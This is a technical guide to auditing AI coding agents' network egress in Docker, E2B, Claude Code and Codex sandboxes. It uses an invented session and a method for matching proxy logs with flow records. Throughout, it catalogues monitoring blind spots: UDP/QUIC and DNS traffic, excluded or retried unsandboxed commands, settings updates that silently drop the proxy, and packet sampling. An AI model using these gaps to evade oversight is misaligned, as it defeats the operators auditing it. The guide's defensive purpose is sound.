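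Docker can also record individual HTTP requests. An organisation can write rules for particular HTTP methods, paths and query parameters, as Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes. When a policy requires Docker to authorise each HTTP request, Docker writes a separate record with the method, host, port and path. With such rules for the ticket system, action A should produce 12 of these records, including one for the DELETE. The records omit the query string, even though a rule can match on it. They also have no field for the server's response status, so an auditor would learn that the agent tried to delete ticket 298 but not that the server refused.

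None of the listed fields contains byte counts or connection duration. In version 0.37.0, released July 24, Docker added an outcome record for each allowed connection, with its success, latency and error type. Latency normally means a delay, such as the time a connection takes to open, so this field probably wouldn't distinguish a 40-minute WebSocket from a one-second request.

A denial in these records doesn't always mean that Docker blocked the traffic. A sample in the reference has the decision `AUDIT_DECISION_DENY` and the enforcement mode `audit`. Docker introduces the sample as a blocked request, but defines `audit` as a mode that records decisions without enforcing the policy. An auditor has to read the two fields together, as with the `accept` and `block` in Fortinet's log.

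An approval in Docker's log can be mistaken for a request that left the sandbox. If a policy requires a person to approve a destination, Docker blocks the first request and records that it needs approval. When the person agrees, Docker writes a second record with the decision `AUDIT_DECISION_APPROVAL_ALLOW` but does not resend the request. The second record shows only that later requests are allowed.

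In June, the audit records stayed on the developer's machine, according to Docker's *Audit logging*. Since August, Docker has also been able to store them in its cloud for 90 days and forward them to a company's security monitoring system. The local copy is outside the sandbox, but a developer can still edit or delete it, so a company that wants a record independent of its developers should use cloud delivery. Docker writes local records to a temporary file and finishes the file after five minutes, 1,000 events or 50 MiB, whichever comes first. A tool that collects only finished files can therefore be five minutes behind.

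The audit log covers only sandboxes on developers' machines. Docker also runs sandboxes in its cloud, where network decisions go to a separate log. If a developer moves a sandbox there with `sbx move`, its later connections will be missing from the audit log.

### E2B's option to use the customer's proxy

E2B instead lets customers supply both the proxy and its log. This option was in private beta as of October 25, according to E2B's *Bring your own proxy (BYOP)*. The customer gives E2B the address of a SOCKS5 proxy and, if needed, a username and password, which can differ for each run.

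E2B intercepts each outbound TCP connection on the host machine, with no interception software inside the sandbox. The host checks the connection against the customer's allow and deny lists and sends it to the proxy if the lists permit it. The agent therefore can't evade the proxy by ignoring an environment variable or opening a TCP socket directly.

E2B applies the lists before traffic reaches the proxy, so blocked connections never get there. The customer's log therefore has no equivalent of Squid's `TCP_DENIED` line, and an agent that tries 50 forbidden hosts looks the same in the log as one that tries none.

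If the customer allowed a connection by hostname, E2B passes the hostname to the customer's proxy, which looks it up. This makes a false hostname much less useful. If a program connects to an unapproved server but puts a permitted hostname in its TLS handshake, the proxy looks up that hostname and connects to the permitted host, so the unapproved server receives nothing.

E2B illustrates the rules with a sandbox that allows every hostname but no addresses. A request to `https://api.ipify.org` goes through the proxy. So does a request to `http://1.1.1.1`, because an HTTP request includes a host, although the host the proxy receives here is an address. E2B blocks `https://1.1.1.1` because the connection has no SNI and no address rule permits it. SSH and PostgreSQL's traditional handshake also have no SNI or HTTP host, so they would probably need an address rule, and the proxy's log would then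 contain only the address.

### UDP around the customer's proxy

E2B tunnels only TCP to the customer's proxy. UDP traffic, including DNS, QUIC and HTTP/3, leaves the sandbox the usual way, subject to the allow and deny lists. The proxy cannot log this traffic because it never receives it.

E2B's proxy is invisible from inside the sandbox, which makes it hard to evade but also means that a browser there has no proxy setting to keep it off HTTP/3. If the lists permit UDP, the browser will use HTTP/3 wherever a site offers it, and those pages will be missing from the proxy's log.

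A strict list should help, since a browser that can't use UDP will normally fall back to TCP. E2B's documentation doesn't state whether permitting a hostname also permits QUIC to that host, but the example that allows every hostname hints that it doesn't. In that example, DNS packets to `8.8.8.8`, Google's public resolver, get out only because E2B automatically makes an exception for them, which would be unnecessary if hostname rules covered UDP in general. A customer can check by loading a page that offers HTTP/3 and looking for a TCP connection in the proxy's log.

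The DNS exception leaves the same gap as in INNOQ's sandbox, because the lookups go to Google's resolver without appearing in the customer's log.

The log can also stop showing TCP connections. If the proxy is unreachable, E2B makes TCP connections fail instead of sending them out directly, so an outage stops the work but doesn't create unrecorded TCP traffic. Changing the settings is more dangerous, because an update to a running sandbox's network settings replaces all of them. A customer who sends a new allow list without repeating the proxy's address switches the proxy off. Traffic then goes out directly, and the proxy's log looks as if the agent had stopped using the network. Customers can guard against this by making changes with a script that always includes the proxy, then reading back the sandbox's configuration to confirm that the proxy is still set.

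### Actions A to E in both products

Suppose that the agent repeats its session in late November, first in a Docker sandbox with UDP egress off and rules that permit all five hosts. The ticket system's API key is in Docker's proxy, so that traffic takes the `forward` route, and the headless browser doesn't use the proxy setting. The list of allowed requests might be:

```
SANDBOX  TYPE     HOST                 PROXY           RULE            REASON  LAST SEEN        COUNT
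bug-311  network  api.example.com      forward         domain-allowed          09:01:28 26-Nov  12
bug-311  network  docs.example.org     transparent     domain-allowed          09:02:05 26-Nov  1
bug-311  network  browser.example.net  forward-bypass  domain-allowed          09:05:00 26-Nov  1
bug-311  network  git.example.org      network         domain-allowed          09:50:00 26-Nov  1
bug-311  network  db.example.net       network         domain-allowed          09:55:00 26-Nov  1
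```

The 8 MB push and the table deletion each appear as a count of one. The browser's first attempt to load the documentation page would be among the blocked requests because it used UDP.

This log may be better than Squid's for investigating open connections. It records policy decisions, which Docker makes when a connection opens, so an investigator at 09:25 could probably find the WebSocket's host while the connection was still open. Since version 0.53.0, Docker has closed stalled connections after about 30 seconds so that clients can reconnect after a network change. Docker doesn't define "stalled", but if the term covers quiet WebSockets, repeated reconnections would raise the entry's count.

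In the E2B sandbox, suppose that the customer sets no lists, so all traffic can leave. For the push, the customer's SOCKS5 proxy might log this:

```
09:50:06.240  run-4471  CONNECT 203.0.113.60:22  203.0.113.60  succeeded  6.2 s  sent 8,020,000  received 7,373
```

The upload is obvious here, but the hostname is missing.

| Action | Docker's policy log | Docker's audit records | Customer's proxy log with E2B |
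|---|---|---|---|
| A. 12 API requests | Host and count | Host, port and time; method and path with HTTP rules | One connection, with duration and bytes |
| B. Page over HTTP/3 | A blocked UDP attempt, then the host of the TCP retry | The TCP retry; not stated for the blocked UDP | No entry |
| C. 40-minute WebSocket | Host and count; no messages | Host, port and opening time; no messages | One connection, with duration and bytes; no messages |
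| D. Git push over SSH | Host and count; no upload size | Host, port and time; no upload size | An 8 MB upload; hostname not stated |
| E. Three database queries | Host and count; no queries | Host, port and time; no queries | One connection, with duration and bytes; hostname not stated |

The table assumes that the proxy logs durations and bytes in both directions, but whether it does depends on the software the customer chooses. "Not stated" appears under E2B because E2B, in its description of the option, promises a hostname only for connections that a hostname rule allowed.

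If the Docker sandbox's operator turned on UDP egress and allowed UDP to the documentation site, action B could succeed over HTTP/3. Docker documents hostname recovery only for TCP, and its explanation of the `network` value dates from when UDP was always blocked. Docker therefore does not document how a permitted QUIC connection appears in the log. Until it does, operators who need a complete record should leave UDP egress off.

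In September, Docker's *Configure an upstream proxy* described an experimental setting, similar to a feature of E2B's, that forwards allowed traffic through a company's own proxy and supports SOCKS5. That proxy could supply the byte counts and durations that Docker's own records lack. Before relying on it, an operator can check whether non-HTTP traffic takes the same route by making test connections over SSH and to a database.

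## Claude Code and OpenAI Codex: local proxies for shell commands

Docker Sandboxes puts the whole coding agent inside a virtual machine. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, can also run directly on a developer's computer and sandbox only the shell commands they start, such as `curl` or `git push`. Each filters those commands' traffic through a local proxy. The agent program and several of its tools run outside the sandbox, so even a complete log of the commands' traffic would cover only part of the agent's network activity.

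### Claude Code's sandbox

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic. A developer can turn it on on macOS, Linux or WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. On Windows itself, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux and WSL2, it runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no connection to the computer's real network. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Claude Code runs the proxy outside the sandbox and sets `HTTP_PROXY`, `HTTPS_PROXY` and `ALL_PROXY` so commands can find it.

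The proxy checks each connection's hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the developer when a command needs a new host. An entry in the allowed list without a port number allows every port on that host. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt TLS, so it relies on the hostname that the client supplies.

| Traffic from a sandboxed command | Result |
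|---|---|
| `curl`, npm or Git over HTTPS | Reaches an allowed host through the proxy |
| Git over SSH on Linux or WSL2 | Reaches a host allowed on port 22 through the proxy |
| Git over SSH on macOS | Fails, even for an allowed host |
| Plain `ssh`, `scp` and most database drivers | Fail, even for an allowed host |
| UDP, including HTTP/3, and ICMP | Cannot leave the sandbox |

Git over SSH works on Linux because Claude Code sends the SSH connection through a tunnel to the proxy. On macOS, the tunnel cannot authenticate to the proxy. Even when the tunnel works, the proxy can record a push only at the connection level.

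The error message shows whether a failed connection reached the proxy. If `curl` requests a host that isn't allowed, the developer gets a prompt or `curl` gets a 403 response. A database driver that doesn't use the proxy variables gets "Operation not permitted" on macOS, "Network is unreachable" on Linux, or a failed name lookup on either. The proxy never receives the driver's connection and can't log it, so an auditor would have to search the transcript for these messages to find out whether the agent tried to reach a database.

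### Traffic outside Claude Code's proxy

Sandboxed commands can reach the network only through the proxy, so a log of the proxy's traffic could cover everything they send to outside hosts. But Claude Code has several ways to run things outside the sandbox.

The first is a setting called `excludedCommands`, which Anthropic recommends for tools that don't work in the sandbox, including database clients. A matching command runs with the developer's full access to files and with no network proxy. If a developer excludes a script to let it reach one database, the script can also reach every other host on the internet. Claude can edit a script in the working directory, so Anthropic advises the developer to approve and review each run.

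Exclusions depend on the exact text of the command. If a developer on Linux excludes `git push *`, `git push origin main` runs outside the sandbox, but the same push stays inside if the agent uses `git -C` or puts a `cd` in front of it. An auditor who counted pushes from a proxy log would find only those that ran inside the sandbox.

When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code includes the denied host in the command's result, and the model may retry the command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the developer normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows `curl` commands also lets a `curl` retry run without a prompt. The proxy's record could then end with a refusal even though the agent got the data a few seconds later, so a refused connection doesn't prove that the agent never reached the host.

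Finally, many of Claude Code's tools run outside the sandbox, including web fetching, web search, local MCP servers, and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points in a session. Web fetching follows separate permission rules instead of the list of allowed domains, so an agent may be able to fetch a page that the proxy would block if the agent used `curl`. A local MCP server that connects to PostgreSQL could run all three queries in action E without the agent starting any sandboxed commands.

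| Exception | How to close it |
|---|---|
| Excluded commands | Remove the entries from every settings file that Claude Code uses |
| Retries outside the sandbox | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` |
| All commands, if the sandbox cannot start | Set `failIfUnavailable` to `true` |
| Web fetching, local MCP servers and hooks | Run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine |

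An organisation can enforce the second and third settings on its developers. If it enforces the second, Claude Code also ignores exclusions in a project's files. Developers can still add exclusions to their personal settings, and Anthropic offers no way to prevent this.

The most reliable fix is to run all of Claude Code in a container whose firewall lets traffic out only through a proxy, as in simedw's sandboxes. Commands excluded from Claude Code's sandbox still have to use that proxy, as do hooks and MCP servers that run in the container.

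### Logging Claude Code's traffic

Anthropic's sandbox guide doesn't describe a traffic log for the built-in proxy, with or without the experimental setting `network.tlsTerminate`. That setting makes the proxy decrypt TLS so it can replace a placeholder in a request with a real password or API key.

Operators who want to log traffic have to supply their own proxy. Anthropic offers two ways to do this, and they affect filtering differently.

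In the first, the operator runs a proxy on the same computer and gives Claude Code its port numbers. The settings are `network.httpProxyPort` and `network.socksProxyPort`, according to *Network & Proxy*, an unofficial copy of the settings reference. The operator's proxy replaces Claude Code's, so Claude Code's list of allowed domains, approval prompts and check for local addresses no longer apply to traffic sent through the operator's proxy. An operator who installs a proxy only for logging and leaves it open to all destinations therefore removes the filter.

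An operator can also easily replace only half of the built-in proxy. Sandboxed commands can use either an HTTP or a SOCKS proxy. If the operator sets only the HTTP port, traffic through the built-in SOCKS proxy won't appear in the operator's log. Squid doesn't accept SOCKS connections, so an operator who uses Squid needs a second program for them.

The other way is to keep the built-in proxy and set `HTTPS_PROXY` to the address of a company proxy elsewhere on the network. Claude Code checks each host against its own list and tunnels permitted connections through the company proxy, which logs a CONNECT tunnel for each one. The company proxy does not log connections that Claude Code refused, the same gap as with E2B, but the refused hosts appear in the command results.

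For most companies the second way is better because it keeps the filter in place and stores the log on another machine. An excluded command runs with all of the developer's permissions and could alter a log on the developer's own computer.

### Codex's network settings

Codex starts from a stricter default than Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands that Codex runs on a developer's computer have no network access until the developer turns it on. Codex's proxy has its own setting, `network_proxy`, which is experimental and also off by default. The two settings produce each of the three outcomes that an auditor has to distinguish:

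| Network access | `network_proxy` | What happens to a command's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | Codex blocks it |
| On | Off | It goes directly to any destination, and the proxy has no record |
| On | On | The proxy filters it and can record each decision |

A developer can easily choose the configuration in the middle row by mistake. Turning on network access so that the agent can install a package gives the agent unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on the proxy. Companies can avoid this by managing the proxy settings centrally.

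With both settings on, Codex runs an HTTP proxy at `127.0.0.1:3128` and a SOCKS5 proxy at `127.0.0.1:8081`. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives these default addresses and lists SOCKS5 and UDP over SOCKS5 as enabled by default. The proxy blocks all outside hosts until the operator adds rules that allow them.

Codex can therefore carry UDP traffic that Claude Code's sandbox would block. Few programs can send UDP through SOCKS5, but an agent could write one. An operator whose tasks don't need UDP should set `enable_socks5_udp` to `false`.

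Programs that ignore the proxy variables should fail in Codex, as they do in Claude Code. DNS tools such as `dig` don't use those variables, so the macOS sandbox blocked their lookups, according to a developer's April note accompanying a fix in a mirror of OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026). The fix may let these lookups bypass the proxy, so an operator should test `dig` on the installed version.

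### Full and limited mode

The proxy has a full mode and a limited mode, and OpenAI intends the limited mode for read-only access. The best description of limited mode is in a copy of the proxy's README in another project, *zerobox-network-proxy*. According to this copy, limited mode allows only the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS and blocks all SOCKS5 traffic.

The copy contains contradictory descriptions of how limited mode handles HTTPS. According to one passage, the proxy blocks CONNECT requests in this mode unless it decrypts TLS. According to another, CONNECT stays open as a tunnel and the restriction doesn't apply to HTTPS. If the second is correct, an agent in "read-only" mode could still delete a ticket over HTTPS.

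OpenAI's code supports the first account. *feat(network-proxy): add embedded OTEL policy audit logging* (mcgrew-oai, 2026) added audit events to the proxy, including a denial for CONNECT requests in limited mode. An operator can check a particular version by sending a harmless POST request over HTTPS.

### Codex's audit events

Codex can export its logs through OpenTelemetry, a standard way for programs to send logs and measurements to a collecting server. Export is off by default. In February, mcgrew-oai added code that logs the network proxy's decisions, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the export includes the proxy's "allow or deny events". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists typical events in the export but doesn't include any from the proxy.

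Each event is called `codex.network_proxy.policy_decision`. The opening summary of mcgrew-oai's change uses two older names, `domain_policy_decision` and `block_decision`, so a script based on that summary would find nothing. These are the main combinations of values:

| Scope | Decision | Source | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `domain` | `allow` | `baseline_policy` or `decider` | The host passed the check |
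| `domain` | `deny` | `baseline_policy` or `decider` | The host failed the check |
| `domain` | `ask` | `decider` | The host needs approval |
| `non_domain` | `deny` | `mode_guard` | Limited mode forbids the method |
| `non_domain` | `deny` | `proxy_state` | The proxy was off, or it refused a Unix socket |
| `non_domain` | `allow` | `proxy_state` | The proxy permitted a Unix socket |

The baseline policy is the operator's list of hosts, and the decider is a second check that can permit a host that isn't on the list. A Unix socket connects two programs on the same computer.

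So Codex logs allowed connections as well as denials, which makes these events much more useful to an auditor than a list of blocks. An event for action D might contain the following, if the push went through the SOCKS5 proxy:

```
event.name                  codex.network_proxy.policy_decision
event.timestamp             2026-10-07T09:50:00.018Z
network.policy.scope        domain
network.policy.decision     allow
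network.policy.source       baseline_policy
network.policy.reason       allow
network.transport.protocol  socks5_tcp
server.address              git.example.org
server.port                 22
http.request.method         none
```

The protocol can be `http`, `https_connect`, `socks5_tcp` or `socks5_udp`. It shows how the client used the proxy, which may differ from the protocol it used with the server. If Git had sent its SSH connection through the HTTP proxy, the event's protocol would be `https_connect` even though the tunnel contained no HTTPS.

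Neither mcgrew-oai's list nor the copied README includes a field for bytes or duration. Codex makes the decision before any data flows, so it could record them only by writing a second event when the connection ends. According to the README, the events deliberately leave out the full URL, path and query. They can contain an HTTP method, but not for requests inside an undecrypted tunnel. For HTTPS, an event therefore contains less than a connection-level record.

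There is also no separate field for the IP address the proxy connected to, which Squid's default log would include. OpenAI warns that its check of a hostname's address is only a best effort, because the name could resolve to a different address by the time the proxy connects.

Two combinations are easy to misread. The first is the decision `allow` with the reason `not_allowed`, which normally accompanies a denial. This can occur when the decider permits a host that isn't on the list. A script that counts blocked connections by searching for `not_allowed` would include these allowed connections too.

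The second involves limited mode, where one request can produce two events. If the agent sends a plain HTTP POST to a permitted host, Codex first records `allow` because the host is on the list, then `deny` because limited mode forbids the method. The POST never leaves the computer, but an auditor who filters for `allow` would report it as sent.

### How far the events depend on Codex

Codex's own software produces the events, so they are less independent than a company proxy's log, but they don't depend on what the model writes. Codex ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration file, so an agent cannot redirect the export by editing the project it is working on. The developer can still change the settings for their own account.

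Codex sends events in batches and sends any that remain when it shuts down. If it crashes, the last few events may be lost. An investigator who checks the collecting server during a session may also not see the latest events until the next batch arrives.

Two other Codex events, `codex.websocket_request` and `codex.websocket_event`, appear to describe Codex's own connection to the model, which can use a WebSocket. They can look like records of a command's traffic because they include durations and an entry for each message, but they wouldn't describe the rented browser in action C.

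Codex's web search is also separate from the proxy. By default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so the proxy has no request to record.

### OpenAI's own use of Codex

In its May account of how its staff run Codex, OpenAI describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The sample configuration allows `*.openai.com` and Microsoft's login site, blocks the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, and restricts web search to the cached index.

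OpenAI exports Codex's events, including the text of users' prompts, and reads them alongside alerts from endpoint security software, which monitors the programs on an employee's computer. When that software reports something suspicious, an AI agent looks up the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and any relevant network decision, then passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI argues that ordinary security logs show what happened, such as an attempted connection, while Codex's logs help explain why. OpenAI also uses the events to measure how often the sandbox blocks a connection or asks for approval.

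The company is describing its own product and gives no figures on how many incidents the logs helped to explain or how much traffic they missed. But combining the two sources is sound, because the endpoint software can also detect programs that bypass Codex's proxy.

OpenAI's configuration lets Codex run certain commands outside the sandbox without approval, including `gh pr view`, which reads a pull request from GitHub, and `kubectl logs`, which reads logs from a Kubernetes cluster. Both normally contact a server, but these connections probably don't produce proxy events because the commands run outside the sandbox. Codex's tool events should still record that the commands ran. OpenAI chose commands that only read data, which limits the damage an unrecorded connection could do.

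### Actions A to E in both tools

Suppose the agent repeats its session on Linux, first in Claude Code and then in Codex. Both permit all five hosts, and no command runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code sends its traffic through a company proxy that permits port 22 and doesn't decrypt TLS. Codex runs in full mode with its proxy and event export turned on.

| Action | Claude Code, with the company proxy's log | Codex, with its audit events |
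|---|---|---|
| A. 12 API requests | One tunnel, with duration and bytes | One `allow` event, with host and port |
| B. Page over HTTP/3 | A tunnel over TCP if the browser uses the proxy; otherwise the page fails with no entry | An `allow` event for TCP if the browser uses the proxy; otherwise the page should fail with no event |
| C. 40-minute WebSocket | One tunnel, normally logged at the end; no messages | One `allow` event at the start; no duration or messages |
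| D. Git push over SSH | One tunnel to port 22; 8 MB if the proxy logs uploads | One `allow` event for port 22 if SSH is set up to use the proxy; no upload size |
| E. Three database queries | The driver fails, with no entry | The driver should fail, with no event, unless it supports SOCKS5 |

Codex's events would be more useful to the investigator who looked into the refund at 09:25, because the WebSocket's host could already be on the collecting server. Claude Code's company proxy would be more useful for finding the 8 MB upload.

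In this session neither tool lets traffic out unrecorded, but the developer still needs the database. In Claude Code, the developer will probably add the query script to `excludedCommands` next. The script then connects directly, all three queries succeed, and the agent deletes `order_backup`. The company proxy records none of this, so its log is the same as when the driver failed.

On a Mac, the push in action D leads to the same choice. The developer can exclude Git's network commands from the sandbox, which removes the push from the proxy's log, or switch the repository's address to HTTPS and keep the push in the sandbox. HTTPS is the better option for Git. Most database drivers have no such alternative, so anyone who excludes a database script should first check that the database keeps its own audit log.

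## Comparing proxy logs with other records to find what is missing

The excluded database script deleted a table without adding a line to the company proxy's log. To find traffic like this, an operator needs a record that doesn't depend on the proxy. Flow records are the usual choice, because a network device can create them for all TCP and UDP traffic that passes through it, whether or not the sending program uses a proxy. Any flow without a matching proxy entry is worth investigating.

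### Where to collect the flow records

*Architecture for IP Flow Information Export* (Sadasivan, 2009) defines an observation point as the place where a device observes packets. The device timestamps the packets there, sorts them into flows and sends finished records to a collector, usually on another machine.

For this test, all egress has to cross the observation point, so a good place for it is the gateway between the sandbox's network and the internet. If the sandbox has another way out, such as an IPv6 route through a different device, traffic on that route will be missing from both records and the comparison won't find it.

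The proxy's own outbound traffic should cross the same gateway. The gateway then records the real destinations of the proxy's connections, and the operator can compare them with the addresses in the ninth column of Squid's log. An observation point between the sandbox and the proxy would show the proxy as the destination of every proxied connection.

Sadasivan also notes that a device can select packets before or after filtering them. If it selects them before, the flows include blocked attempts, which an auditor could mistake for egress. Flow records from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, have an `action` field that separates accepted from rejected traffic, according to AWS's *Flow log records*.

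If the proxy has its own address, any flow from the sandbox's address straight to the internet bypassed the proxy. Checking for such flows is quick, but it doesn't work if the proxy and the agent share an address, as they do when Claude Code or Codex runs on a developer's computer. It also can't detect a proxied connection whose log line was lost in a crash. Matching flow records to proxy log entries one by one can cover both cases.

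### Matching the invented session

Assume that actions B, D and E left the sandbox directly, while A and C went through Squid at `10.0.0.2` without TLS interception. If the collector stores one record per connection, and DNS lookups are set aside, it has five:

```
A  09:00:00.271     90.1 s  TCP  10.0.0.2:40118 -> 203.0.113.10:443
B  09:02:05.320     12.6 s  UDP  10.0.0.5:51544 -> 203.0.113.20:443
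C  09:05:00.009  2,400.6 s  TCP  10.0.0.2:40126 -> 203.0.113.40:443
D  09:50:00.000      6.2 s  TCP  10.0.0.5:41822 -> 203.0.113.60:22
E  09:55:00.210      4.8 s  TCP  10.0.0.5:39970 -> 203.0.113.80:5432
```

The letters are only for the reader, since a real collector wouldn't know them. Squid's log has two lines:

```
1791363690.412   90150 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/200 48210 CONNECT api.example.com:443 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.10 -
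1791366300.640 2400640 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/200 16518400 CONNECT browser.example.net:443 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.40 -
```

The operator, or more likely a script, can match them like this:

1. Subtract the duration from Squid's timestamp to get the start of each tunnel. The first line ends at 09:01:30.412 and lasted 90.150 seconds, so it began at 09:00:00.262.
2. For each flow, look for a tunnel with the same destination address and port, and nearly the same start and end.
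3. Remove each pair from both lists, so that one tunnel line can't account for two flows.
4. List the flows that remain.

| Flow | Destination | Matching proxy line |
|---|---|---|
| A | `203.0.113.10`, TCP port 443 | Tunnel to `api.example.com` |
| B | `203.0.113.20`, UDP port 443 | None |
| C | `203.0.113.40`, TCP port 443 | Tunnel to `browser.example.net` |
| D | `203.0.113.60`, TCP port 22 | None |
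| E | `203.0.113.80`, TCP port 5432 | None |

The ports of the three unmatched flows suggest QUIC, SSH and PostgreSQL. The operator can then check the Git host's audit log for the push and the database's audit log for the queries.

The script should also list proxy log lines that have no matching flow record. If Squid relayed a tunnel that the collector did not record, the flow records are incomplete too, and a short list of unmatched flows is weak evidence that the proxy log is complete.

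A match shows only that the proxy logged the connection, not what the agent did over it.

Some commercial products can do part of this work. Cisco's Secure Network Analytics collects logs from several proxies, including Squid, and matches them to flow records to add URLs and application names. To find what the proxy logs are missing, the operator needs the flows that match no log entry.

### Why the counts mislead

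Here, subtracting the two proxy lines from the five flows gives the number of missing connections, three, without any matching. This works only because the collector made exactly one record per connection.

Many devices close the record of a long connection after a set period, called the active timeout, and start another while the connection is still open. Extreme Networks' *Flow Expiration Criteria* gives the example of a 40-minute flow and a 30-minute timeout, which are also the numbers for action C. The WebSocket would produce one record from 09:05 to 09:35 and a second from 09:35 to 09:45.

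The session then has six flow records and two proxy lines, so subtraction gives four missing connections instead of three. With interception, Squid would write 15 lines, 13 for action A and two for action C. An auditor who compared these with the six flow records might conclude that nothing was missing, although the same three connections bypassed the proxy.

Action B's 30 requests produce a single flow record, while the nearly idle WebSocket can produce dozens, depending on the collector:

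| Collector and setting | Records for the 40-minute WebSocket |
|---|---|
| 30-minute active timeout, no long pauses | 2 |
| 1-minute active timeout | About 40 |
| AWS with 10-minute intervals | At least 4 in each direction |
| Zeek, no pause longer than five minutes | 1 |

IBM's *Always set your device cache-timeout setting to 60 seconds* recommends a one-minute timeout so that traffic reports stay current. If a network team followed this advice halfway through an audit, the number of flow records for long connections would jump even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

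Pauses also split records. A device closes a record when it receives no packets for a period called the inactive timeout. Cisco's command reference for its Catalyst 3850 switches gives a default of 15 seconds, and Extreme Networks' equipment uses a fixed 40 seconds. An agent can easily spend 15 seconds waiting for its model. If the WebSocket carries no packets for that long five times, the Cisco switch will make at least six records, though regular pings would prevent this.

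### Joining the pieces

The collector, or the operator's script, has to join these records before matching them. It can group records that have the same protocol, addresses and ports, then merge those that are close together in time.

A client can reuse a port for a new connection to the same server, so the script shouldn't merge every record in a group. For TCP, it can check whether a record includes the start of a connection. Active Countermeasures' *Fixing Bro/Zeek's Long Connection Detection Problem* describes a long session that Zeek, formerly called Bro, split into several entries. The first had the state `S1`, which means that Zeek detected the opening handshake but no close. The others had the state `OTH` because Zeek had detected neither.

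The script should normally add up the bytes from the joined records, but some devices report running totals. Cisco describes a "permanent" cache in which each report counts everything since the flow began. If the WebSocket received 12.4 MB in its first 30 minutes and 16.5 MB altogether, adding the two reports would wrongly give 28.9 MB.

### Clocks and delays

The proxy and the flow collector timestamp the traffic independently. Cisco tells customers to give both the same time source so that its product can match the two sets of records.

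The start and end times in AWS flow records can be up to 60 seconds late, so the operator has to accept matches that are up to a minute apart. This can produce wrong matches when an agent opens many short connections to one host. If one of them bypassed the proxy, the script might pair it with another connection's log line and report the connection that did use the proxy as unmatched. The number of unmatched flows would be right, but the operator would investigate the wrong one.

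Logging Squid's local port solves most of this problem. The format code `%<lp` records the port Squid used to reach the server. For action A this would be 40118, which is also in the flow record. The script can then pair records exactly by local port, destination port and destination address, unless Squid reuses the local port within the clock error.

The two records also arrive at different times. With the 30-minute timeout, the collector would have a record of the WebSocket at about 09:35, ten minutes before Squid wrote its line. A script run at 09:40 would therefore report the WebSocket as missing from Squid's log. AWS typically takes another five to ten minutes to deliver its records and doesn't guarantee that timing. The operator should wait for the connections to close and the records to arrive before drawing conclusions from a missing match.

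Early flow records are useful to the investigator at 09:25, however. With a one-minute timeout, a record showing the WebSocket's destination would have appeared by about 09:06. Zeek normally logs a connection when it ends, but Corelight's *zeek-long-connections* add-on writes interim entries after 10 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour and so on. The first would have appeared at about 09:15.

### Connections the proxy reuses or opens itself

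Under interception, the 12 ticket requests share one flow, so the script has to match each flow to a group of log lines. Squid can also keep a connection to a plain HTTP server open and reuse it for requests from several clients. One flow may then match lines from two different agents, and it may start before the first request and end after the last.

Squid doesn't contact the server when it refuses a request or answers it from a stored copy, so the log lines for these requests have no matching flow. Their ninth column contains `HIER_NONE`, and the script should ignore them instead of reporting a gap in the flow records.

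The proxy also makes connections that no agent requested, such as DNS lookups or downloads of missing certificates. These show up as unmatched flows from the proxy's address. The operator can list the expected ones, but shouldn't exempt all traffic from the proxy's address, because a flaw in the proxy could let an agent send traffic that the access log omits.

### UDP and QUIC

According to Zeek's documentation, its UDP "connections" are really flows, so Zeek relies on a timeout to end them. *Definition of a connection in conn.log*, a thread on Zeek's community forum, gives the default timeouts as one minute without packets for UDP and five minutes for TCP. If the browser in action B loaded its page, waited two minutes and followed a link over the same QUIC connection, Zeek would log two entries.

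A QUIC connection that migrates also starts a new flow record. The script can't join these records by port, so it has to group them by destination address.

### Gaps in the flow records

A flow collector can miss traffic too, because busy devices may sample packets instead of examining all of them. Sadasivan gives the example of taking every 100th packet. Action E, the connection that deleted a table, involves about 34 packets in both directions. If a device samples one packet in 100 at random, the chance that it samples none of them is 0.99³⁴, or about 71%, so the connection would probably be missing from the flow records. The Git push, with more than 8,000 packets, would almost certainly appear. An operator who uses flow records to check a proxy should turn sampling off.

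A device can also run out of memory. When that happens, Cisco's normal cache closes some records early, which creates extra records but loses nothing. Its permanent cache stops recording new flows once it is full and counts how many it missed.

AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists traffic that its flow logs leave out, including queries to Amazon's DNS server and requests for a virtual machine's instance metadata. An agent that smuggled data out in hostnames, the gap in INNOQ's sandbox, could therefore go unrecorded in both the proxy log and the flow log. AWS logs DNS queries separately if the customer turns that logging on. Flow logs can also skip records because of capacity limits or internal errors, which the `log-status` field marks.

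The simplest way to test the comparison is to generate known traffic. From inside the sandbox, the operator can open one connection through the proxy and try to open others directly over TCP and UDP, all to a server the operator controls. The proxied connection should appear in both logs. If a direct attempt reaches the server but doesn't appear as an unmatched flow, the comparison can't be trusted.

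### Which program opened the connection

Flow records identify the machines in a connection but don't show which program opened it. Flow D went to port 22, but an agent could have opened it with Git, a file-copying tool or a script of its own. A process-level record can narrow down which program it was.

On Linux, an operator can create such records with eBPF, a feature that lets an administrator attach small programs to points inside the kernel. One of these programs can run whenever a process opens a TCP connection and write down the time, process number, program name, addresses and ports. Combined with a record of which process started which, it might give this for the three unmatched flows:

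```
09:02:05.319  run-4471  pid 2210  chrome   started by node    UDP  51544 -> 203.0.113.20:443
09:50:00.000  run-4471  pid 2388  ssh      started by git     TCP  41822 -> 203.0.113.60:22
09:55:00.209  run-4471  pid 2412  python3  started by bash    TCP  39970 -> 203.0.113.80:5432
```

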